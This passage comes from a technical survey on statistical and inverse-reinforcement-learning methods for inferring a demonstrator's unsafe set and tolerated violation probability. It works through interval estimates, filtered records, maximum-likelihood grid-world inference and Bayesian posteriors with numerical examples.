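$$p \mid K, N \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(1 + K,\; 1 + N - K).$$

Its mean, (K + 1)/(N + 2), is also the probability that the next trajectory will end in a violation.

| Record | Posterior | Mean | 95% statement about p |
|---|---|---|---|
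| 5 violations in 100 | Beta(6, 96) | 5.9% | between 2.2% and 11.2% |
| 0 violations in 100 | Beta(1, 101) | 1.0% | below 2.92% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such intervals on simulated benchmark scores for language models, with between 3 and 100 yes-or-no results per dataset. The Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, an improved form of the normal one, contained the true score about as often as their stated confidence implies. The normal interval contained it too rarely, and Bowyer et al. describe Clopper–Pearson as wider than necessary. Their main simulations drew the true score from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes, which favours that interval. For a claim about safety, it is also less serious for an interval to be too wide than too narrow.

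The uniform prior is an odd choice for a demonstrator that supposedly respects a constraint, because it makes a violation frequency near 50% as likely as one near 1%. A Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean of 1%, seems more sensible, but using it instead has the same effect as adding 98 clean trajectories. After 0 violations in 100 trajectories, it lowers the upper bound from 2.92% to 1.49%, and about half the evidence for the lower bound comes from the observer's assumption.

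### From the violation frequency to the tolerated probability

All these intervals are for p, so the observer must assume some relation between p and δ to infer anything about δ. The weakest useful assumption is that the demonstrator complies with its constraint, so p ≤ δ. The lower limit for p is then also a lower limit for δ. After 5 violations in 100 trajectories, for example, the observer can conclude that δ is at least 1.6%. The upper limit for p does not bound δ, because a compliant demonstrator may have a δ far above the risk it runs. It does so only if p equals δ, for example when the constraint binds and the demonstrator can adjust its risk continuously.

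In the three-route example, a demonstrator with δ = 9% uses only Routes B and C and has a violation on about 1.5% of its trips. A demonstrator with δ = 2% would produce the same record. After 10,000 trips with 146 violations, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 1.2% to 1.7%, and after a million trips it would be about 1.44% to 1.49%. With more trips, the interval narrows around the violation frequency and excludes the true δ of 9% more decisively.

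Splitting the count by route helps a little. If all 146 violations happened on the 7,310 trips that used Route B, the interval for that route is 1.7% to 2.3%. This removes the dilution from Route C, but it still measures the route's risk and not the demonstrator's limit, δ. An observer who already knows that Route B carries a 2% risk can infer from a single trip that δ is at least 2%. McPherson and colleagues therefore estimate the limit from the risk of the chosen actions instead of counting violations. Their grid-world demonstrator accepts up to a 25% chance per step of entering any given forbidden cell. No permitted move carries more than about a 1.43% chance, so counting entries would make the demonstrator look many times stricter than it is.

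Even the lower limit on δ is justified only if the demonstrator's actual violation probability p is at most δ. The dock robot that believed the noise to be half its real size rolled off 5% of the time with a δ of 0.05%, so a lower limit of 1.6% on δ would be wrong. A high violation count also does not prove that p exceeds δ. If both are 3%, five or more violations in 100 trajectories still happen about 18% of the time.

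### Records that keep only the successes

The binomial model assumes that violating and clean trajectories have the same chance of being recorded. People who prepare data for constraint inference often break this assumption on purpose. Scobee and Sastry's method, for example, assumes that no demonstration contains a violation, and they warn that a single violating demonstration may lead the method to infer a less restrictive set of constraints. Whoever prepares the data must therefore isolate the successful demonstrations first, a requirement Scobee and Sastry hope future work will relax.

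If the person preparing the data discards a share f of the violating trajectories, the frequency in what remains is

$$p_{\text{kept}} = \frac{p\,(1-f)}{1 - p f}.$$

With p = 5%, discarding half the violations lowers their apparent frequency to 2.6%. Discarding all of them lowers it to zero for any p below 1, so the number of clean runs is then no evidence about p. Suppose a demonstrator makes 100 runs with 5 violations, and the observer receives only the 95 clean ones. The zero-violation formula would give an upper bound of 3.1%, although the violation rate in the full record is 5%. The observer could correct the count by learning only how many runs were discarded.

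Filtering also biases an observer's estimate of the environment's randomness from the same trajectories. Slips that led to violations are missing, so the environment and every action the demonstrator chose look safer than they are.

Keeping the violations in the data can also make the learned policies worse. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested several methods on demonstrations in which some trajectories broke the true constraint. As the share of such trajectories rose, the learned policies violated the constraint more often and earned less reward. The violations came from random actions that the experimenters inserted while generating the data, so the violation rate reflects that noise rather than a tolerated risk.

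### Dependent steps and pooled demonstrators

Steps in the same trajectory are usually correlated, so treating each step as a separate trial can give misleading results. Suppose 5 of 100 trajectories, each 50 steps long, enter the unsafe set and stay there for 20 steps. The record then has 100 unsafe steps in 5,000. If the steps were independent, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the violation probability per step would be 1.6% to 2.4%, and a rate of 2% would imply that 64% of trajectories violate the constraint at some point, but only 5% of these trajectories did.

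The narrow interval is also wrong for the fraction of steps that are unsafe. The data contain only five separate entries into the unsafe set, so the observer should start from the trajectory interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. If each entry lasts 20 of the 50 steps, that interval becomes 0.7% to 4.5% of all steps. Using whole trajectories as the unit avoids the error if the trajectories are independent.

Trajectories from the same person are usually not independent. Suppose ten drivers make ten trips each, and one driver commits all 5 violations. The pooled interval of 1.6% to 11.3% describes none of the drivers well. The driver with 5 violations in 10 trips has an interval of 19% to 81%, while the other nine, with none in 90, have an upper bound of 3.3%. If every driver stays within a personal limit δ and contributes the same number of trips, the pooled frequency gives a lower limit only on the average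 δ, and some drivers may tolerate almost no risk.

Bowyer and colleagues study the same structure in benchmarks where several questions share one passage of text. In their model, each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around an overall rate, and the observer infers both the overall rate and how much the groups vary. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tested on grouped data, only the Bayesian one based on this model kept the right coverage at all sample sizes. Standard errors corrected for grouping still failed on small datasets.

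For drivers, the loss of information depends on ρ, the correlation between two trips by the same driver. With n trips per driver, grouping multiplies the variance of the estimated average frequency by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Ten drivers with 100 trips each and ρ = 0.1 give a factor of 10.9, so their 1,000 trips estimate the frequency about as precisely as 92 independent trips would. Recording more drivers would improve the estimate, but recording more trips by the same ten would add little.

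### When the observer chooses the boundary from the same data

Counting violations becomes circular if the observer must also infer the unsafe set U. An observer who takes U to be a region that no trajectory entered will find zero violations by construction. The bound of 3/N does not apply in this case, because it holds only if the observer fixed U before seeing the trajectories.

The scenario approach, a technique from optimization under uncertainty, accounts for this kind of fitting. Suppose the observer fits d parameters to N demonstrations, each of which rules out some parameter values, and picks the best value that remains. In a convex problem, at most d of the demonstrations determine the answer, and removing any other would not change it. A new demonstration contradicts the fitted answer only if it is one of the at most d that determine the answer once it is added to the dataset. Since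 all N + 1 demonstrations are equally likely to be the new one, the probability of a contradiction is, on average over datasets, at most d/(N + 1).

Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, apply the technique to an expert who faces random situations and always chooses the action with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum of known features, and the observer must infer the d weights. Their guarantee concerns failed predictions. With confidence 1 − β, the expert's choice in a fresh situation falls outside the actions that the learned score ranks first with probability at most ε, provided that

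$$P(K \le d-1 \mid p = \varepsilon) \le \beta.$$

The left side is the binomial probability of at most d − 1 violations in N trajectories when the frequency is ε. Fitting d parameters therefore costs as many demonstrations as having seen d − 1 violations. Fatemi and colleagues also give a simpler bound on the failure probability, 2(d + ln(1/β))/N, which requires more data:

| Parameters d | Demonstrations for ε = 1%, β = 5% | With the simpler bound |
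|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 800 |
| 5 | 913 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 1,568 | 2,600 |

They prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor. In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 parameters, the failure rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/N.

The guarantee can hold without being useful. In one example from Fatemi and colleagues, the learned score ignores half of the expert's decision and ranks a range of actions joint first. The expert's choice is always in that range, so the failure probability is zero, but the observer cannot predict the choice. They avoid this with an estimator that keeps a margin between the demonstrated action and every alternative. For this estimator, the same sample size guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the expert's action is the only one ranked best by the learned score. The analysis requires an expert who never errs, which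 excludes the Boltzmann choice model. It also assumes that the observer already knows which actions are allowed and learns only the objective.

The same counting argument can apply to a boundary. Suppose an observer of the loading dock records the positions of 299 stops, including any past the edge, and draws the boundary at the farthest one. With one fitted parameter, the observer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future stops will lie beyond it. For the robot with δ = 5%, which aims at 9.67 m, the farthest of 299 stops is typically at about 10.2 m, past the dock's edge at 10 m. The method finds a region that the demonstrator rarely leaves, and the 1% depends on how many stops the observer recorded, not on the robot's δ.

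### Checking a policy on fresh trajectories

The same problem of reusing data arises when a program searches for a safe policy. Suppose it tries 20 policies, each with a true violation probability of 5%, and runs each for 100 trajectories. The chance that at least one policy shows at most one violation is 53%. If the program picks the policy with the lowest count, that count will make the policy look safer than it is.

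Lu and Yi avoid this by checking the chosen policy on trajectories that played no part in the search. In their algorithm for learning without a model of the environment, the designer sets a margin ρ, and the search aims for a violation probability 2ρ below δ. For m constraints and an error probability ζ, the algorithm then uses

$$M = \left\lceil \frac{2 \ln(2m/\zeta)}{\rho^2} \right\rceil$$

fresh trajectories per constraint. It accepts the policy only if, for every constraint, the observed violation frequency plus ρ/2 is at most δ. Otherwise it returns "unresolved". Rounding in the test errs towards counting too many violations, so it does not make a policy look safer. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the algorithm accepts no policy that breaks a limit, and it accepts the candidate if its violation probability as measured by the test is at least ρ below every limit.

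For one constraint with δ = 5%, ρ = 2% and ζ = 5%, the check requires 18,445 trajectories and accepts an observed violation frequency of up to 4%. Halving ρ raises the number to 73,778. The formula requires so many trajectories because it covers violation probabilities of any size and doesn't exploit the fact that they are small here. If 4% of trajectories ended in a violation, an exact binomial interval could place the violation probability below 5% with fewer than 2,000 trajectories.

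An "unresolved" policy can still be safe. For example, a policy with a true violation probability of 4.5% satisfies the limit but will usually fail this check. Lu and Yi's other algorithm, which estimates the environment's transition probabilities, also returns "unresolved" when it can find no policy that is safe under every model compatible with its data. They tested it on a simulated power network with a battery, where the limit was 15%. It returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples for each state and action, and found the best permitted policy in all 60 with 5,000.

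Both algorithms learn a policy for a δ that the designer has already chosen, so neither infers a demonstrator's limit. An observer could use the check to test a proposed δ against fresh trajectories from a demonstrator, but this would only detect values that are too low. The demonstrator in the three-route example has violations on 1.5% of its trips, so with a small enough margin, a δ of 1% would fail the check, while 3%, 9% and 50% would all pass.

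## Simulations with a known answer: maximum-likelihood inference in grid worlds

In a simulation, the experimenters choose the unsafe set U and the limit on entering it, so they can check the observer's answer against the truth. Many tests of constraint inference use a grid world, an MDP whose states are the cells of a grid and whose actions are moves to neighbouring cells. The methods in this section use maximum likelihood, which means the observer picks the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable.

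### Hard constraints with deterministic moves

Scobee and Sastry assume deterministic dynamics, so each action leads to exactly one next state. They apply the Boltzmann choice model to whole trajectories. Under a set of constraints C, a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) has probability

$$P_C(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } \xi \text{ obeys } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ obeys } C} e^{R(\xi)}.$$

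A constraint that forbids any of the demonstrations gives the data a probability of zero. Every other constraint leaves the numerators unchanged and reduces Z, which makes the demonstrations more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration. The observer forbids whichever unvisited place the demonstrator was most likely to visit under the model.

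To score a cell, the observer needs the share m of trajectories that would enter it at least once under the current model. The standard algorithm for this model computes the expected number of visits, which counts a trajectory again each time it returns to the cell. Scobee and Sastry modify it to count each trajectory at most once. They score actions and terrain types in the same way, so the observer can compare forbidding a cell with forbidding a move.

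Trying every combination of constraints would take exponentially long, so the algorithm greedily adds the best single constraint, recomputes the model and repeats. After i rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i constraints would remove. This is 75% for two constraints, 70% for three, and never less than 63%. The guarantee covers only the probability removed, so the chosen constraints may still be false.

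The algorithm stops when a new constraint no longer brings the model much closer to the data. Scobee and Sastry measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average log-probability of a demonstration in the record minus its average log-probability under the model. Adding a constraint that removes a share m of the trajectories divides the probability of every demonstration by 1 − m, so the divergence falls by −ln(1 − m). With their threshold of 0.1, the algorithm keeps adding constraints as long as the best candidate removes more than 9.5% of the trajectories.

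The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this rule and matters only because each demonstration rules out the cells it passes through as constraints. Suppose the model already contains all the true constraints, and an unconstrained cell lies on 9.5% of its trajectories. The chance that N demonstrations all miss that cell is about e^(−0.1N), or 37% for 10 demonstrations and less than 0.01% for 100.

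In the main test, a simulated agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner and prefers short paths. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly inferred constraints on a terrain type, an action and some cells. It missed a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed. Scobee and Sastry also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten random datasets for each setting. The algorithm inferred fewer false constraints with more demonstrations or a higher threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the data closely even though many of its constraints were false.

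They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot-square cells. They first inferred a reward from walks without the obstacle, rather than assuming one. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room. It missed some of the obstacle's cells, because the ones it had already marked made the rest unlikely to be visited, and it wrongly marked three free cells. A hard-constraint model has no parameter for accepted risk, so the method could not estimate how much risk of hitting the obstacle the volunteers would tolerate.

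False constraints in unvisited places remain a problem for newer versions of this method. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer shared constraints from demonstrators with different preferences. On a 6-by-6 grid, half of their 20 trajectories came from an agent that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm marked the water correctly but also marked several ordinary cells that neither agent had visited. The stopping rule may have contributed. Shah and colleagues present it as equivalent to a threshold on the KL divergence, but their formula sums the log-likelihood over all trajectories instead of averaging it. With 20 trajectories, a threshold of 0.1 on the sum would accept a cell as a constraint even if only 0.5% of trajectories enter it.

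### Why random moves need a different likelihood

Scobee and Sastry's formula gives each trajectory a probability based on its reward. When moves are random, the demonstrator chooses only its actions, and chance partly determines the trajectory. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example to show what happens if the observer keeps the formula and multiplies in the transition probabilities. The agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100.

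Without discounting, the safe path has weight e, the lucky shortcut has weight e/2, and the unlucky shortcut has almost none. The formula therefore predicts that one trip in three is a lucky shortcut and that unlucky shortcuts almost never happen. No policy can produce this pattern, because half of all shortcuts are unlucky.

This mistake can lead an observer to infer constraints that don't exist. The shortcut has an expected reward of −49.5, so even an unconstrained agent would avoid it. But an observer who expects the agent to take it on a third of trips would treat its absence as evidence of a prohibition. Each trip without the shortcut would multiply the odds of a prohibition by 1.5, and ten such trips would multiply them by 58.

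McPherson and colleagues avoid the problem by using causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's choices, given the state it is in when it chooses:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid x_t)\Big].$$

The ordinary entropy of a trajectory also includes the randomness of the transitions. Gleave and Toyer point out that a model that maximizes it is therefore biased towards actions with uncertain outcomes. Maximizing expected reward plus causal entropy avoids this bias.

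The resulting policy follows from the recursion for Q and V in the first section. It is known as the soft Bellman recursion because it replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman recursion with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. In state x, the demonstrator chooses an allowed action a with probability

$$P_C(a \mid x) = e^{Q_C(x,a) - V_C(x)}.$$

An action is allowed if it satisfies the one-step limits ψ. In the shortcut example, this model gives the shortcut a probability of about e^(−50.5), so its absence from the demonstrations is not evidence of a constraint.

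### The ratio F

To compare constraints, McPherson and colleagues start with a base set C⁰, which may be empty, and consider adding one candidate to make a larger set C⁺. They define

$$F_{C^+,t}(x) = \frac{e^{V_{C^+,t}(x)}}{e^{V_{C^0,t}(x)}},$$

where V at time t covers everything from that time to the end. Adding a constraint removes actions and so cannot raise V, which means that F lies between 0 and 1.

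If the demonstrator has only one choice to make, F is the probability that it would pick an action the candidate allows, according to the base model. Each allowed action then becomes more probable by a factor of 1/F:

$$P_{C^+}(a \mid x) = \frac{P_{C^0}(a \mid x)}{F_{C^+}(x)}.$$

Equation 15 in McPherson and colleagues' paper, the version for a whole sequence of actions, has a misprint. The probability under C⁺ appears on both sides, so the equation could hold only if F were 1. The probability on the right should be under the base set C⁰.

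In the three-route example, an unconstrained demonstrator takes Route A 66.5% of the time, so F for excluding A is 33.5%. Each choice of B or C is therefore 1/0.335 ≈ 2.99 times as probable if A is forbidden. If the demonstrator never takes A in 20 choices, the likelihood ratio in favour of the constraint is 2.99²⁰, or about 3 billion.

For tasks with many steps, McPherson and colleagues prove that F can be computed backwards in time:

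$$F_{C^+,t}(x) = \sum_{a \text{ allowed by } C^+} P_{C^0}(a \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ln F_{C^+,t+1}(x') \mid x, a\big]\Big).$$

At the final time T, no choices remain and F = 1. The algorithm works back from there to the start, computing V for the base set and F for every candidate in the same pass. It adds the candidate with the lowest F at the starting state to the base set, then makes another pass for the next round. If moves are deterministic, the exponential reduces to the F of the one next state. F at the start is then the share of trajectories that obey the candidate, which is 1 − m in Scobee and Sastry's method.

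With |X| states and |A| actions, McPherson and colleagues report that a pass takes on the order of |X|²(|X| + |A|) operations, the same as for the deterministic method. The first factor is the number of pairs of current and next states, and the second is the number of candidate constraints, since any state or action might be forbidden. Their published algorithm also loops over the T time steps and every action, which multiplies the count by T|A|. On a 9-by-9 grid with 9 actions and 20 steps, the total is about 106 million operations per pass, which a computer can handle easily. A grid with ten times as many cells along each side would take nearly a million times as many operations, unless the program skips the cells that a move cannot reach.

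### Why the ranking is exact only on average

Ranking candidates by F at the start assumes that the likelihood of a whole demonstration depends on the constraint only through the starting state. To check this, we can add up the log-probabilities of the actions along one recorded path. Each step contributes Q − V, and Q contains the *expected* value of the next state, while the V at the next step belongs to the state the demonstrator actually reached. The two do not cancel. Comparing C⁺ with C⁰ for a path x₀, x₁, …, x_T gives

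$$\ln\frac{P_{C^+}}{P_{C^0}} = -\ln F_{C^+,0}(x_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ln F_{C^+,t+1}(x') \mid x_t,a_t\big] - \ln F_{C^+,t+1}(x_{t+1})\Big).$$

McPherson and colleagues use only the first term, and Liu and colleagues repeat their formula in their survey. The terms in the sum average to zero over the randomness of the environment, so the ranking is right on average but can be wrong for a particular record. Gleave and Toyer similarly note that, in reward learning, the terms cancel if the demonstrations follow the true transition probabilities exactly, which a finite sample might not do. They consider the approximation reasonable for large datasets.

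For example, suppose a random event brings the demonstrator to the three-route junction on 10% of its trips, and on the other 90% it has no choice to make. A trip that reaches the junction and avoids A favours the constraint by a factor of 2.99, and a trip that doesn't reach it provides no evidence. F at the start is 0.335^0.1 ≈ 0.896, so the approximation gives every trip a factor of 1/0.896 ≈ 1.12. After ten trips, the total is 2.99. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten trips reached the junction, in which case the observer gets a likelihood ratio of 2.99 for the constraint even though the data provide no evidence about it.

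The error in the likelihood ratio can be large even with 100 trips. Usually between 4 and 16 of them will reach the junction, so if none uses Route A, the true ratio can range from about 80 to about 40 million. The approximation gives 57,000 in every case, so an observer using it would score a junction visited 4 times the same as one visited 16 times.

If someone has removed the violations from the record, the extra terms no longer average to zero, because safe outcomes appear more often in the record than the transition probabilities imply. In both cases the observer can get the exact likelihood of the recorded actions by including the sum. This takes little extra computation, since the backward pass already computes F for every state and time.

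### Estimating the limit from the riskiest chosen action

The observer still has to infer the limit ψ(x) for each candidate cell. McPherson and colleagues note that lowering a limit can only remove actions, which reduces F and makes the remaining actions more probable. The most likely limit is therefore the lowest one that still allows everything the demonstrator did. Their estimate is

$$\hat\psi(x) = \max\Big\{\max_{\text{demonstrated } (x_t, a_t)} P(x \mid x_t, a_t),\; \Psi(x)\Big\}.$$

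The inner maximum is the largest one-step probability of entering x among the actions the demonstrator chose. Ψ(x) is the floor from the first section, which ensures that every state from which the agent could enter x has at least one action that satisfies the limit on x.

This maximum-transition estimator calculates each action's risk from the known dynamics, so it requires no observed violations, and an accidental slip into x does not change the estimate.

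If the demonstrator complies with its limit, every action it chooses has a risk of at most ψ(x), so the largest of these risks is also at most ψ(x). The estimate can therefore exceed the true limit only because of the floor. On McPherson and colleagues' slippery grid, where the floor is about 1.43%, the estimator would return 1.43% even for a demonstrator that accepts at most 1%.

Apart from the effect of the floor, the estimate of δ is biased downward. In the three-route example, a demonstrator with δ = 5% takes Route B with probability 73.1% and Route C otherwise. Route C has no risk, so the floor is zero. After n choices, the estimate is 2% if the demonstrator has taken Route B at least once and 0% otherwise. The probability of never taking Route B is 0.269ⁿ, which is 26.9% after one choice, 7.2% after two and 1.9% after three.

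More choices never raise the estimate above 2%, although any δ from 2% to just below 10% fits the record equally well. By convention, the estimator reports the lowest value in this range. This is cautious for a robot that will copy the limit, but it may understate the violation probability the demonstrator tolerates.

The demonstrator may also rarely take its riskiest allowed action. If it takes an action 1% of the time when given the choice, there is a 37% chance that the action never appears in 100 such choices. In a long task, the riskiest allowed action may be a poor one that the demonstrator takes only by mistake, so the estimate can keep rising slowly as the record grows.

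A maximum is also very sensitive to errors. If the demonstrator with δ = 5% carelessly takes Route A once in 1,000 choices, or someone wrongly records one choice as Route A, the estimate jumps from 2% to 10%. That limit allows every route, so the observer concludes that there is no effective constraint. A demonstrator with no constraint would have taken A about 665 times, so the other 999 choices are overwhelming evidence for a limit. They don't affect the estimate because the model gives a forbidden action a probability of exactly zero, so a single use of A rules out any limit that forbids it. A model that allowed for a small rate of mistakes would treat the single use of A as an exception.

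### The experiment on a slippery grid

McPherson and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations from their eight-direction grid, with its 10% chance of a slip. The agent tries to reach a goal by a short path and can stay in place once it gets there. It follows the Boltzmann model that the observer assumes, and the observer knows the reward and the slip probabilities. The test therefore shows how the algorithm performs when all its assumptions hold.

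The first three constraints greatly raised the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the gains were much smaller after the fourth. The fifth was also a true constraint, and McPherson and colleagues write that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by then. According to their results caption, however, some true constraints lay outside the area the demonstrations covered, and at the sixth step the algorithm missed these and chose a false constraint on the edge of that area.

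A stopping rule would have had to be well tuned to stop the algorithm after the fifth constraint. The gains fell off after the fourth, but stopping there would have left out a true constraint, and going one step past the fifth would have added a false one. McPherson and colleagues report a single dataset, so we cannot tell how often the algorithm finds five true constraints before its first mistake.

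The experiment provides much less evidence about the limits. McPherson and colleagues set ψ to 25% for every unsafe cell and for every candidate that the algorithm considered, so the algorithm did not have to infer it. It could not have identified ψ anyway, because the grid offers too few levels of risk. Away from the edges, a move enters a given neighbouring cell with probability 90% if the agent aims at it and 1.43% if it aims anywhere else.

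| Limit ψ on an unsafe cell | Moves allowed from a neighbouring cell |
|---|---|
| below 1.43% | none |
| from 1.43% to just below 90% | all except the one aimed at the unsafe cell |
| 90% or more | all |

In this grid, a demonstrator with a limit of 2% behaves exactly like one with a limit of 25% or 80%, so the maximum-transition estimator would return about 1.43% in all three cases for a cell that the demonstrator never aims at. If the true limit were 25%, that estimate would be about 17 times too low. If the demonstrator aimed at a cell even once, the estimate would be 90%, which allows every move and so removes the cell from consideration. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm can locate the unsafe cells, but not whether it can infer how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

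A test of tolerance would need moves with many levels of risk. For example, wind might push the agent towards an unsafe cell with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on where it stands. A demonstrator with a limit of 25% would accept the first three risks and refuse the last, and the estimator should return 20%. Experimenters could repeat this with several true limits to see whether the estimates rise with the limits. The demonstrations would have to include places where the risky move saves time, because otherwise the agent would seldom choose it.

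### From cells to continuous motion

Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, extend Scobee and Sastry's method from grids to the continuous motion of robots and people by approximating that motion with a table. They divide the state space into cells and the possible controls into a few fixed values. For each cell and control value, they simulate the true motion from the centre of the cell for a short time Δt and record the cell in which it ends. They also record every candidate constraint region that the simulated motion crosses, so that the model cannot jump over a forbidden region within a step.

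Their main test uses a pendulum whose state is its angle and angular velocity. A simulated demonstrator must bring the pendulum to a goal state in 5 seconds with as little torque as possible while avoiding one forbidden region. The observer considers 100 candidate regions of equal size. Equal sizes matter because a larger region removes more trajectories and so tends to score higher whether or not it is the true one. Stocking and colleagues generated demonstrations for 100 random pairs of start and goal states and kept the 65 that succeeded.

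With a suitable time step Δt, the true region ranked among the five most likely after nine demonstrations, for tables of 100 to 1,600 cells. A random guess would put it there 5% of the time. With 100 cells and a time step of 0.2 seconds, the method did badly because the pendulum often could not leave a cell within one step, so the model wrongly treated it as stationary. With 400 cells or more, the choice of time step mattered much less. Adding cells improved the model's prediction of the pendulum's motion up to about 900 cells, but barely improved the ranking of constraints beyond 400.

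A second test uses an inverted pendulum of variable length, a simple model of a person standing up from a chair. Stocking and colleagues hope clinicians can use the method to find the movements that patients with lower back pain avoid. The state has four dimensions, and the table has 2,500 cells and 15 control values. After five simulated demonstrations, the two most likely regions largely coincided with the true one, even though its borders did not line up with those of the candidate regions. The computation took about five minutes on one processor core.

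Stocking and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that the top-ranked region is a real constraint. Let Φ be the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator enters the region, and let q be the observer's prior probability that the constraint exists. After N demonstrations that all avoid the region, the probability is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-\Phi)^N (1-q)}.$$

The published formula has a minus sign in the denominator, which can give probabilities above 1. With q = 50%, Φ = 30% and N = 9, the corrected formula gives 96% and the published one 104%. Even 96% is too high if the observer picked the region as the best of 100 candidates, because the formula treats that region as the only possible constraint.

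All these tests use deterministic motion and hard constraints, so they involve no tolerated risk. Adding chance constraints to the table would cause two further problems, the first of which is rounding. On the loading dock, a robot that aims at 9.67 m has a 5% risk of rolling off. A table with half-metre cells rounds that aim to the cell centre at 9.75 m, where the risk is 10.6%. With 10 cm cells, the centre is at 9.65 m and the risk is 4.0%. A table that is fine enough to locate a boundary can therefore be too coarse to measure how much risk the demonstrator accepts near it.

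The second problem is that a one-step limit depends on the length of the step. If each step carries an independent 1% risk, a 5-second task has a total risk of 22% with 0.2-second steps and 40% with 0.1-second steps. The observer chooses Δt for convenience, so an estimate of ψ is meaningful only together with its time step.

For larger continuous problems, even a coarse table has too many cells. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the causal-entropy model but learns a cost function instead of adding cells to a list.

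## Simulations with a known answer: Bayesian inference of constraints and risk levels

A maximum-likelihood method returns one set of constraints, even if several sets explain the demonstrations equally well. A Bayesian observer instead gives each candidate set a prior probability and updates it to a posterior probability using the demonstrations.

For example, suppose a one-way shortcut on a grid passes through two cells, and the demonstrator never uses it. A ban on either cell would close the shortcut, so the data are consistent with a ban on the first cell, the second, or both. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm would mark one cell and stop, because a second ban would remove no further trajectories. If each cell has an independent 50% prior probability of being unsafe, and the data make it very unlikely that both are safe, the posterior probability that each cell is unsafe is about two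 thirds. This matters if a later task passes through only one of the cells.

### The joint posterior for the unsafe set and δ

For a chance constraint, each candidate is a pair of an unsafe set U and a tolerated violation probability δ. Given demonstrations D, the posterior is

$$P(U, \delta \mid D) \;\propto\; P(U, \delta) \prod_{t} \pi_{U,\delta}(a_t \mid x_t),$$

where P(U, δ) is the prior and π is the probability that a demonstrator with that constraint chooses action a_t in state x_t.

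In the three-route example, the observer knows the unsafe set, and δ's only effect is to exclude routes. Suppose the three possibilities have equal priors and the demonstrator chooses B, then C, then B again.

| Candidate | δ | Probability of choosing B, C, B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10% or more | 0.245 × 0.090 × 0.245 = 0.0054 | 3.6% |
| A excluded | at least 2%, below 10% | 0.731 × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.1437 | 96.4% |
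| A and B excluded | below 2% | 0 | 0% |

The equal priors favour small tolerances, since they put two thirds of the probability on values of δ below 10%. An observer with a uniform prior on δ from 0 to 100% would start with a 90% probability of "no constraint", which would fall to 29.7% after the three trips and to 1.6% after three more with the same choices. The data therefore soon outweigh the prior about which routes the demonstrator excludes.

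All values of δ between 2% and 10% predict the same behaviour, so the likelihood is constant over that interval and the posterior keeps the prior's shape there, however much data there is. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean approaches 6%, and even after a million trips the central 95% of the posterior runs from 2.2% to 9.8%. With a prior uniform in log δ, the mean is 5.0%.

The choice of prior affects predictions. Suppose repairs lower the risk on Route A to 6%. The first prior gives a 50% probability that the demonstrator now considers A acceptable, and the second gives 32%. McPherson and colleagues' maximum-transition estimator gives a limit of 2%, so under that estimate A would still be unacceptable.

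If the unsafe set is also unknown, the prior on δ can decide which set looks more likely. Suppose the 10% risk on Route A and the 2% risk on Route B are of skidding into a ditch. Both routes also cross a ford, where the car gets stuck with probability 40% on A and 5% on B. If a demonstrator uses B but never A, two explanations predict the same choices. The demonstrator may be limiting the risk of skidding, with a δ between 2% and 10%, or the risk of getting stuck, with a δ between 5% and 40%.

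With equal priors on the two unsafe sets and a uniform prior on δ, the posterior approaches 81% for the ford and 19% for the ditch. The ford is more probable only because its interval of δ is wider, 35 percentage points against 8. With a prior uniform in the logarithm of δ, the probabilities are 56% and 44%. Reporting only the more likely unsafe set would hide this dependence on the prior.

A change in conditions can distinguish the two explanations. If dry weather lowers the ditch risk to 1% on both routes, a demonstrator who cares only about the ditch can use A again and will take it on about two trips in three. One trip on A would rule out the ford explanation, and each trip that avoids A would multiply the odds in favour of it by 2.99.

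### Allowing for careless choices

The posterior of exactly zero for "A and B excluded" depends on the assumption that the demonstrator never breaks its constraint. To relax it, the observer can assume that the demonstrator ignores the constraint on a small share η (eta) of its choices:

$$P(a) = (1-\eta)\,P_{U,\delta}(a) + \eta\,P_0(a),$$

where P₀ is the Boltzmann choice model without a constraint. With η = 1%, the posterior after B, C, B is 3.7% for "no constraint", 96.3% for "A excluded" and 0.004% for "A and B excluded". The last candidate is still very unlikely, but it could recover if the demonstrator chose C on all later trips.

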